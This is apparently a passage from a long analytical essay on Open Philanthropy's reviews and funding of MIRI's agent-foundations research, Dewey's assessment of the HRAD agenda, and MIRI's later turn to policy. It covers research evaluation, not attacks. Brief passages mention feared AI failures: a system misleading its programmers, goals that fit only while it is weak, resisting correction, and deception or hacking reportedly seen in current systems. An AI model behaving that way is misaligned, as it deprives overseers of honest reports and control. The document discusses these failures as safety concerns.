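Soares replied that it fails in the paper's own coin-toss example, which the authors had built for that purpose. In that example each coin toss settles a batch of questions ten times as large as the last, and nobody learns a batch's answers until it is over. Suppose the pool contains one forecaster who always says heads, one who always says tails and one who always says 50%. After three tails and a head, which settle the first 1,111 questions, the heads forecaster has lost 111 points and the 50% forecaster about 278. With η = 0.1, the heads forecaster has about 17 million times the weight of the 50% forecaster. The average forecast for the next 10,000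 questions is therefore almost 100% heads, although a fresh toss will decide them all. Its expected loss is 0.5 points per question, twice that of the 50% forecaster.

Soares added that the obvious fix, letting the weights decay over time, also fails. This is because the latest batch always holds about nine tenths of the answers. A much smaller η would prevent the overconfidence in this example, but only because the method would hardly learn anything. The paper's algorithm in effect uses one question from each batch. Over many batches, the forecaster who always says heads and the one who always says tails each lose about 0.5 points per question on that sample, while the one who says 50% loses 0.25, so the algorithm can identify the best forecaster.

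The reviewer's algorithm doesn't work here, but some of the complaint was fair. The reviewer had said that if the standard method failed, the authors should explain why, and an expert in this field had read the paper without finding the explanation. The authors had also wrongly written that a 2013 theorem about delayed answers required the delays to be bounded. As the reviewer pointed out, it only requires them to grow more slowly than the number of questions. The theorem still doesn't cover the coin-toss example, where a forecaster can wait for 1,000 of the first 1,111 questions to learn an answer.

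The other external reviewer distrusted the same example for a different reason. The authors had used it to argue that the usual measure of success, *regret*, was unsuitable. Regret is how much more a forecaster loses than the best member of the pool. In random environments it is usually averaged over the coin tosses, and by that measure the forecaster who says 50% does very well, so the reviewer saw no reason to replace it. This is a reasonable objection to the authors' new measure. Soares did not answer it specifically, although he said he agreed with pretty much all of that review. The objection doesn't help the exponentially weighted average, which also does badly by the usual measure.

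### Two dull papers and one conflict

A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was "not extremely impressed" but wrote that others might feel differently about its significance. Soares replied that he shared this view, and he did not try to show that either of the two logical-uncertainty papers was impressive. He was interested in how they were related. One gives a way to respect logical relations between mathematical claims, and the other a way to learn statistical patterns in them. He had been surprised to find that the simple brute-force methods for the two goals did not fit together.

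Learning patterns and respecting logic are compatible goals. For example, a distant digit of π must be one of the ten digits from 0 to 9. Giving each a probability of 10% matches the pattern in the known digits, and the probabilities add up to 100%, as logic demands. But Soares later explained that the straightforward algorithm for either goal rules out achieving the other. The search for a method that could do both led to logical induction.

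Soares thought the reviewers had judged the wrong step. He said the hard part began when Garrabrant noticed that AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, fails when it has to reason about itself. Garrabrant then identified two abilities that AIXI might be missing and saw that the obvious ways of providing them conflicted. After that, Soares said, it was fairly easy to prove that an algorithm could have either ability, and the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took less than a week. The reviewers' estimates ranged from a day or two for any competent graduate student to a couple of weeks for a postdoc or junior professor, plus a month or two to write a correct proof.

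Soares's claim is testable, because if he was right, people who saw both papers should have valued them more than people who saw only one. Before the reviews, he gave a 70% chance that Christiano would think the two papers together were legitimate progress on logical uncertainty. The published reviews are anonymous, so we can't tell from them whether Christiano did. One technical adviser who had read MIRI's blog post called the conflict between the two methods "perhaps more interesting" than *Inductive Coherence* itself, but was still not very optimistic. That caution was reasonable at the time, because such a conflict matters much more once somebody has overcome it, and most of the reviewers had not seen the result that MIRI had as evidence of doing so. An expert's later praise for logical induction supports Soares's judgement of where the work was heading, though it doesn't prove that the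 two papers were necessary steps.

### Errors, prior work, premises and aims

Soares quoted and answered 24 passages from the reviews. Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy classified these comments, so the sorting below is mine, and several would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of comment | Passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | 2 | The gaps in the proof |
| Missing link to prior work | 3 | The standard forecasting method |
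| Rejected premise | 5 | Future AI will not reason by proving theorems |
| Misread aim | 9 | The algorithm is too slow to use |
| Point that Soares simply accepted | 5 | The lack of natural examples |

The counts don't measure how good the reviews were, because Soares chose which passages to answer. He left out, for example, a suggestion to compare *Inductive Coherence* with 1960s research on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

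The other error was in a MIRI blog post, where Soares wrote that the axioms of probability require every statement that could be deduced in principle to have a probability of either 0 or 1. An adviser pointed out that this holds only for distributions that respect all the logical relations between statements. Soares conceded the point, and added that a distribution that ignores those relations won't help anyone reason about logic.

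The two external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* contradicted each other on prior work. One listed nine papers and theses on delayed answers and thought the paper should have used the existing framework. The other knew of no other work on unbounded delays and called the setup "pretty novel". Their disagreement is a clear case of review noise. Soares accepted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, since MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". An adviser declined to give the theorem-prover paper credit for one of its ideas because the idea had not been through peer review, but Soares pointed to a 2014 conference paper that the adviser had missed, which presented it.

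The disagreements about premises were mostly well informed. One adviser thought that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that a reasoner using probabilities would avoid the self-reference problems of logical systems. Soares agreed with most of this and traced the dispute to two other beliefs. He thought that smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI comes first more easily than the advisers believed.

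Another adviser preferred a different style of research and wanted more studies of whether an actual system behaves reasonably, like the then-recent work on double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way to train AI systems by trial and error, systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Double Q-learning fixed this and also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

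Several criticisms were based on a misunderstanding of MIRI's aim. Two reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm was hopelessly slow. Soares replied that MIRI wanted an ideal theory of reasoning about mathematical claims and the outputs of programs, not a practical algorithm. Earlier ideal theories could not be computed at all, he argued, so even an absurdly slow algorithm was progress. The objection about speed is a mismatched judgement because it no longer applies once a reviewer accepts that aim.

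A related criticism still stands after the correction. One of those reviewers also asked how someone deciding quickly could know whether the algorithm's current probability was close to its final value, and suspected that no program could work this out. An adviser noted that the paper's standard allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it eventually corrects itself. Even an idealised theory of reasoning with limited computing power should cover what happens when that power runs out. Soares replied to the adviser that MIRI was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps first. That is a reason to wait for an answer, but the adviser could reasonably doubt that one would come.

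Seven of the nine misread aims came from the technical advisers, and four of those were guesses at MIRI's reasons, made in answer to a question on the form. Soares's corrections to these guesses were often mild. One adviser speculated that MIRI cared about logical uncertainty because it expected agents to rewrite themselves until they matched a formal theory of rationality. Soares found this scenario relatively plausible but gave it low priority. He cared about logical uncertainty mainly because systems with a better theoretical basis are likely to be safer, a reason the adviser had also mentioned. The adviser rated the paper low because its technical contribution was small, so a better guess would probably not have raised the rating.

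### What Soares thought had gone wrong

In late October 2016, while MIRI was raising money from the public, Soares discussed the review with critics on an online forum. He took most of the blame for the misunderstandings.

When Soares gave *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, he meant that the paper was poor evidence of what MIRI could do. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be poor evidence, and that the advisers' reviews would still be informative. He believed the advisers, too, would need to talk to MIRI about the technical details to see why the papers mattered. He was therefore surprised when Open Philanthropy gave considerable weight to the advisers' reviews in its grant decision, and its staff were surprised that he was surprised.

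Soares's conversations with Dewey had gone wrong in another way. Early on, Dewey asked which specific failure an advanced AI would exhibit if, and only if, its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, but later thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly doesn't choose its research that way, and that he considered it a bad test of which research will matter in the long run. In the written reply he had described MIRI's method, which is to imagine designing a safe AI in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and to look for obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome even then.

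About halfway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned from MIRI. It revealed many misunderstandings, including places where Dewey had taken away a very different idea from the one Soares believed he had conveyed. There was this much confusion even though Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had a background in alignment research. Soares concluded that he should have spent far more time asking Dewey to explain MIRI's views back to him. This is the restatement test, which here came late and almost by accident.

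Soares gave this account after a disappointing verdict, and it comes from one side. But it includes a good deal of self-criticism, and he cites a specific document, Dewey's summary, that Open Philanthropy's staff could have disputed.

### Should MIRI have sent its best papers?

Gregory Lewis, a critic on the forum, was not persuaded. Because doubts about the technical quality of MIRI's work were well known, he thought it an odd mistake to submit anything other than the papers that academics would most admire. He was also worried by MIRI's defense that even experts couldn't appreciate its work without long discussions. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent more than 100 hours on the agenda, and outside specialists had read the papers. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track or wasn't producing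 much good research, and he compared MIRI's explanation to the claims of a mystical tradition.

Soares replied that Open Philanthropy's conditions had left him little choice of papers to submit, since MIRI had produced only ten directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. If he had wanted results that looked impressive on their own, he said, he might have replaced the two logical-uncertainty papers with Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between programs and the paper on the grain of truth problem. He had submitted the grain of truth paper, but said that Open Philanthropy declined to review it because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. Before the reviews, Soares had estimated at least a 40% chance that external reviewers would rate that paper "good", higher than for any of the four they read.

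This only partly answers Lewis. The conditions explain why the grain of truth paper was missing, but Soares does not say that they ruled out Critch's paper. He seems to have sent the work he considered most important to the agenda, while the external reviewers would judge technical quality. Even so, Lewis thought Open Philanthropy's comparison with one to three years of a graduate student's output was harsh, because the reviewed papers were only a selection of MIRI's work.

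Lewis's second argument is harder to answer. An organisation that explains bad reviews by the depth of its ideas can explain any bad review. Soares had predicted the lukewarm reception, so he did not invent the explanation after the fact. But a group whose research was mediocre, and who knew outsiders thought so, would have made the same prediction. Soares accepted that Lewis's scepticism was reasonable and that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer successes. He also expected the problem to shrink as MIRI got better at explaining itself, since the field had no textbooks or courses yet. Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably, and lost.

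### Is unclear writing evidence against the work?

A month later the argument resumed around *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), a post by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt had reservations about MIRI but found the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". The post argued that much of MIRI's work went into framing problems for the first time, and that once a problem is framed, its solution may be easy.

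Steinhardt, one of the four technical advisers, answered that the reviewers had cared about framing too. One external reviewer had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to study, and saw no sign that its authors had considered the question. Another had questioned whether the main theorem of *Asymptotic Convergence* meant what MIRI's website suggested. In Steinhardt's view, nobody can judge a definition separately from the theory it can support. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviews had paid these matters significant attention and that the original complaint had not done them justice.

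Cotton-Barratt had talked to MIRI's researchers over about three years, and thought their failure to get some ideas across was a reason to doubt those ideas, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But the researchers had sometimes failed to convey a point and then succeeded more than a year later. For example, Cotton-Barratt had once believed that decision theory was pretty irrelevant to AI safety, but had since come to see how it could matter.

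An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that experience. Suppose a donor gives an idea a 50% chance of being valuable, and knows that researchers fail to explain worthless ideas 90% of the time. If they fail to explain valuable ideas only 30% of the time, a failed explanation should lower the donor's estimate to 25%. If they fail with valuable ideas 60% of the time, as they might in a very young field, it should lower the estimate only to 40%. Cotton-Barratt's position was close to the second case. In Cotton-Barratt's summary, Open Philanthropy's review was more sceptical, on the view that if MIRI couldn't clearly express the value of the work, there might not be much value in it.

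Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, thought people should expect clear explanations of research to take time. In her account, an idea starts out vague in one researcher's mind, becomes something a few colleagues can share, then something a field finds interesting without agreeing on its value, and finally work whose value everyone in the field recognises. She thought no AI safety research had reached the final stage. She considered it healthy for researchers to respond to pressure for clarity by putting effort into explaining what they already do, but thought that choosing topics because they are easy to explain might steer them away from the most important ones.

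Cotton-Barratt agreed with the distinction, but suspected that MIRI did too little of the healthy kind. Salamon guessed that about half of its research effort already went into clarity. Cotton-Barratt wanted MIRI to keep the motivation for a piece of mathematics separate from the mathematics, so that readers could assess each on its own. He also wanted it to state its real reason for an assumption, even if that reason was a slightly incoherent intuition. Another participant, who had attended a MIRI workshop, could explain one of its ideas at a party but got completely lost when trying to write it down.

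The reviews suggest that the prose was seldom the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy's external reviewer praised the writing of the theorem-prover paper, and an adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was significantly better written than the average conference submission. Opinions of *Asymptotic Convergence* differed, but even its harshest reviewer called it "generally pretty well-written" apart from the proofs. Readers repeatedly failed to find a reason to want the results. The theorem-prover paper gave them one that didn't depend on any view about advanced AI, since people already want software that can safely replace its own code. MIRI gave most of its reasons for wanting the logical-uncertainty results in blog posts and conversations rather than in the papers.

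## How Open Philanthropy judged the whole agenda, and why its funding rose

In 2017 Dewey posted an assessment of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) on a public forum. He considered whether anyone should want the theory that MIRI was trying to build, which reviews of single papers could not show. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI's staff had commented on a draft. Many disagreed with parts of it, and some disagreed with each other. Dewey thought he had very likely got some things wrong, but he decided against heavy revision because he preferred to publish a clear statement of what he believed at that point, so that people outside a small circle could respond.

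### MIRI's case in four steps

Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of MIRI's case. Dewey felt that none of them captured MIRI's views very well, and they did not persuade the staff, so he fell back on a shorter argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
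2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to understand reasoning and decisions first.

The description would have to cover learning from evidence, making choices, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about other agents that may have far more computing power, but it could ignore efficiency. Dewey compared the project to basic science, in which people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing were bothered by a missing explanation and found truths nobody could have predicted.

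Dewey agreed with much of this. He found existing theories such as AIXI unsatisfying, mostly for the same reasons as MIRI, and accepted that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing well enough to justify confidence in it, but he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

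Soares replied in public that the four steps were a decent summary of why MIRI gave priority to HRAD, but he would have changed the third to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design process make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. As an example, he said that the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. Soares did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs. He expected that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it.

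Dewey therefore came close to passing the restatement test, which the 2016 reviewers never took. Soares's correction made the third step milder, but none of Dewey's main objections depended on the stronger version. His verdict on HRAD is the clearest informed disagreement in the episode.

### From 25% to 10%

Dewey tentatively gave HRAD about a 25% chance of producing a description that people could apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI expected from HRAD.

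Dewey also expected the theory to lose its value when applied to real systems. Someone might describe a neural network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network works or fails. Approximations that a practical system could compute might not keep the properties that made the theory attractive, although he had gathered no evidence on this. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017.

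Dewey thought that if HRAD reached a high level of maturity and researchers did little other alignment work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered his estimate to that figure because HRAD lacked strong supporters among AI researchers.

But Dewey thought some other alignment work was more promising. He favoured an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Ordinary training rewards a system for its output and leaves it to find its own way of deciding. Under this approach, trainers would teach the system to reason in steps that match human examples or win human approval, so it could reach a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. A rough idea of what people want could be enough. Christiano argued that even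 a system with a very vague understanding of humans could guess that they would not approve of being killed, and that one with roughly the right idea would keep asking its users instead of manipulating them. Dewey added that designers could train systems to check with people in unfamiliar situations.

Dewey was about 75% confident in this comparison, though he again put a question mark after the figure. He was not more confident partly because learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in systems far more capable than people, and partly because some piece of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary. After accounting for the alternatives, he lowered his estimate of the chance that HRAD would be very helpful to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to decisions.

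Dewey did not explain how he got from 20% to 10%. If the 75% were the chance that learning from humans makes HRAD unnecessary, and the two questions were independent, he would have got 20% × 25% = 5%. His 10% implies that HRAD would still be needed in half of the cases where it could help, which is reasonable if HRAD matters most when learned reasoning fails. Dewey also said that the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whose judgement he respected, raised the lowest probability he was willing to give, so his 10% partly reflects deference to the people he was assessing.

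HRAD could still be worth funding despite the 10% estimate, because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could use money at once, whereas most projects in the field also needed a lot of the funder's time. However, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from drawing more AI researchers into safety, and HRAD attracted few of them. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep the agenda going and to show whether it deserved more, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

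### What silence from other researchers can show

Dewey treated the unfavourable 2016 reviews and the scarcity of advocates as evidence against HRAD for two reasons. He expected a reasonable number of AI researchers to recognise good basic science even when its style was unfamiliar to them. He also thought that a theory applicable to current systems would interest the people working on them.

Dewey thought that MIRI's position outside academia and its unacademic writing explained part of academics' indifference to HRAD, but not most of it, because other topics that MIRI had proposed did attract academics. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify human values, and on corrigibility, which means building an AI that does not resist correction. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.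 MIRI's position and writing style were the same for all these topics, so they can't fully account for the neglect of HRAD.

His other reason is weaker. He found the reviewers' descriptions of the papers thoughtful and, as far as he could tell, accurate, and argued that they would have been less accurate if poor communication had driven the verdicts. But Soares's reply to the reviews had corrected several accounts of MIRI's aims, mostly those by the technical advisers, though often only mildly.

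Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers championed it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication, and still thought highly of the work. The same explanation could apply to AI researchers' lack of support for HRAD.

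Dewey answered that he had independent grounds for his opinion of the decision theory. To his knowledge, a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated it, and he had seen no good objections. He had no such grounds for HRAD, because his technical advisers, whom he trusted most to evaluate it, were mostly unconvinced.

That answer is consistent, but it changes the basis of the argument. In both cases Dewey sided with a few careful readers, and everyone else's silence counted for little. He said the advisers' assessment was probably his biggest single piece of evidence here. The argument therefore rests largely on the opinion of four people, though it sounds like the verdict of a whole field. By the same reasoning, one careful and highly qualified reader who admired HRAD should have changed Dewey's view noticeably.

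### Does HRAD address particular failures?

Dewey had understood that MIRI's case did not depend on any specific way AI might go wrong. As he described it, fundamental understanding was valuable because it would protect designers from unforeseen problems. Soares wanted less emphasis on these, saying that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. But he repeated that its work on logical uncertainty was not aimed at any particular failure. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face logical uncertainty, and that understanding how it reasons under that uncertainty should help developers direct its reasoning towards the right goals.

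Dewey found this confusing and asked which HRAD topics addressed which failures, if foreseeable failures guided the choice of research. MIRI listed some of the failures it expected: a system might push towards extreme solutions, its goal might match the intended one only while it was weak, or it might have reasons to mislead its programmers. MIRI expected progress on a basic problem to help a little with many of these, and said it would choose different problems if it expected different failures. Dewey replied that he was thinking more about this so that he could respond well, and the exchange went no further.

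MIRI's position is coherent. A medical researcher can study the immune system because infections, cancers and allergies all involve it, without linking each experiment to one disease. But this position leaves funders without the most natural test of progress, which is whether each result helps solve a particular failure.

Soares and Dewey also had different kinds of precedent in mind. Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. His examples of useful theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave engineers concepts for posing and checking problems. Dewey had been looking for cases where somebody had used a complete description of an AI system to repair it. Soares said he wasn't sure whether they disagreed or had miscommunicated.

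### An early renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. A year earlier it had decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, a total of $3 million. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing its support sooner than planned. It had received a very positive review of logical induction, and it had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

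MIRI had introduced logical induction, which treats degrees of belief as market prices, as a method that "outpaces deduction". Suppose a simple program prints an endless list of true statements, and proving each one takes twice as much work as proving the last. The fiftieth proof would need about a million billion steps, so someone who believed only what they had proved would fall ever further behind the list. A logical inductor learns that the list is reliable, and eventually gives each new statement a probability close to 1 as soon as it appears. The theory shows that such a reasoner is possible, but not how to give an AI good goals.

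The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and rated as outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar degree and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. It remained sceptical because the balance of its advisers' opinions had not changed, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

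Easier signalling and the method for setting the amount were both unrelated to the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and that the increase depended on its ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that its grantees would not depend on it too heavily.

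### Should one review count for so much?

A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence for an agenda when the funder asked more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of being very valuable, and that outstanding researchers are enthusiastic about 30% of valuable agendas and 5% of worthless ones. If the funder asks one such researcher and that researcher is enthusiastic, its estimate should rise to 40%. If it asks five and only one is enthusiastic, its estimate should rise to 16%. If it asks ten and only one is enthusiastic, its estimate should fall to 4%.

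Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person for some time, but did not say how many candidates it had tried. Most of the 2016 reviewers shouldn't count among them, because they had never seen logical induction. So the new verdict was not simply the most favorable of a dozen reviews of the same result. It may have been the first from a leading machine learning researcher outside the funder's circle of advisers.

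The criteria address a real complaint from Gregory Lewis, who had bet against MIRI's next review. He pointed out in a comment under *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?* that the people blogging about logical induction were former MIRI staff or already within its sphere of influence. That objection was harder to make against a reviewer whom the whole machine learning community admired. The first criterion still favoured people with some sympathy for the subject, and the second gave the existing advisers another say. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it set the criteria before it found the reviewer or wrote them afterwards to describe someone who had impressed it.

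Open Philanthropy drew the narrow conclusion that the review justified. A single expert can't show that an agenda is probably right, but can refute the claim that no excellent researcher sees value in it. Dewey's estimate had relied on a weaker form of that claim. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab based on such a review alone, and that its good opinion of MIRI's values and history also mattered.

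### The money went mostly to other research

| General support | Amount | Period | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | The attitude it would signal |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | About half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgements |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgements |

The 2019 grant came on top of the 2017 one, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records that the funder added to the 2019 grant that November. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the remaining 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, although Open Philanthropy usually tried not to exceed half. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy described the pros and cons as basically the same as before. Its yearly support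 had grown to three and a half times its level at the 2017 renewal without any new argument about the research.

By then MIRI was mainly working on other projects, begun in 2017, to find a basis for powerful AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. It kept most of this work secret. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, later explained that the institute feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence. The money therefore paid largely for secret research that the enthusiastic reviewer, who had assessed logical induction, had not assessed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that it would probably want an easier-to-evaluate case for MIRI's research by 2018, but most of the research had since become harder to evaluate.

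General support permits this because the funder backs an organisation and lets it choose its projects. But it limits how much a review of the organisation's papers can inform the decision, since a favourable review of past work is some evidence of the researchers' ability and much weaker evidence of what they will do next.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Progress had been too slow for the time he thought remained before AI matched people across the board. MIRI's leaders stayed just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals.

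Some public theoretical work continued alongside this. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as something to derive rather than assume. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. They also revised the paper on optimal estimators that had divided the 2016 reviewers and published it in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

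The 2020 grant seems to have been the funder's last to MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, a page compiled from other sources, lists the funder's support as running from 2016 to 2020 and totaling about $14.8 million. The four grants in the table and a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety add up to almost exactly that amount.

### Why MIRI gave up agent foundations

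By January 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people (MIRI, 2024). It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had foreseen. One colleague dissented in a note to the same post, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could produce theory useful for safety standards.

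The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work could yield significant results soon enough, because AI capabilities had advanced so fast. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and described being out of a job for over a month without finding funding.

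One reader of MIRI's announcement asked why the institute, if it wanted governments to stop AI development to gain time, would not pay for the research to be done in that time. A MIRI staff member answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought it was good that agent foundations work existed.

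MIRI later received money again from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and launched the funder with his wife, Cari Tuna, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that their fortune has supplied most of its money. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) ran its first fundraiser in six years and said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. It raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped roughly triple its reserves. MIRI mostly campaigns and advises on policy, so these gifts don't reverse the funder's view of the HRAD papers.

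### What ten years have tested

In 2016 the technical advisers had agreed that HRAD was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and the most capable systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The advisers were right about the kind of AI that would matter. Much of Dewey's 25% had depended on the possibility that advanced AI would have an unfamiliar design. To use invented numbers, suppose he gave unfamiliar designs a 40% chance, and thought HRAD had a 40% chance of applying to them and a 15% chance of applying to designs like those of 2017. His overall estimate would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 25%. Ruling out unfamiliar designs would lower it to 15%.

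Sabien denied that MIRI's position had ever depended on the type of AI. On this view, any system capable enough to do what people most want from AI will be extremely hard to make safe, and deep learning makes this harder because developers grow such systems without understanding them. This may well be right about the danger, but it does not help HRAD, which was meant to be part of the remedy. A theory of ideal reasoning is useful to engineers only if it describes something about the systems they build. MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent suggests that its leaders also thought the type of AI mattered to the solution.

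MIRI's leaders and Open Philanthropy's advisers both lost faith in agent foundations as a way to make AI safe. The advisers had doubted that the theory would fit the first advanced systems, while Soares and Yudkowsky came to doubt that it would be ready in time. In 2014 Soares had expected it to help on both short and long timescales. By late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI to reach human level in under ten years.

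Dewey was right that learning from humans would suit early advanced AI, since companies now train their models on human text, examples and approval. Nobody has shown that this approach keeps much more capable systems safe. Dewey also expected that, if people lacked important understanding, some informative failures would appear early enough to learn from. Sabien says that deception, hacking and brittle stand-ins for the intended goal have appeared in current systems, as MIRI predicted. Both can be right, but Sabien does not trace any of these failures to the gaps that HRAD was meant to fill, which is the connection Dewey hoped such failures might reveal.

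In 2016 Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI would bring benefits beyond its research, and worried about how it communicated. MIRI's largest recent effect has come through communication, with a bestselling book by Soares and Yudkowsky that MIRI says members of Congress found valuable. This supports Open Philanthropy's hope, although the evidence comes from MIRI and the policies it wants do not yet exist.

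Academics have since taken up another form of theory-first safety research. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) brings together researchers from cryptography and other fields who want precise definitions of safety and systems with provable guarantees. They argue, much as Soares and Fallenstein did, that testing cannot rule out a class of problems. But they study protocols and mechanisms rather than how an ideal agent should reason. This fits Dewey's reading that AI researchers were unenthusiastic about HRAD itself, not about foundational work in general.

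**Whether a finished theory would help.** Dewey's 20% applied only if HRAD reached a high level of maturity, and it never did. Sabien considers the agent foundations team a clear success whose ideas have become basic to discussions of agency, but influencing discussion is different from helping engineers build a safe system. One reader who followed the team's departure wanted the research to continue so that it could use a period when AI systems do much of the work. That would weaken the objection that the theory cannot be ready in time, but not the advisers' older doubt that a finished theory might describe none of the systems people actually build.

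## How machine-learning conferences review conceptual alignment papers

Open Philanthropy chose MIRI's reviewers one at a time, and Dewey spent about 100 hours on the agenda. A paper submitted to a large machine learning conference gets far less attention. A few strangers read it alongside several others, usually within a month, and score it on a form used for every kind of research. That includes *conceptual alignment papers*, whose main contribution is an argument, definition or theorem about aligning AI, with few or no experiments.

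The leading conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three are very large and run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference, and its 18,054 reviewers wrote about four reviews each. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to its main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. That left about 13 papers for each *area chair*, the senior reviewer who weighs the reports on a paper and recommends a decision. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of the 2025 submissions.

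### From submission to decision

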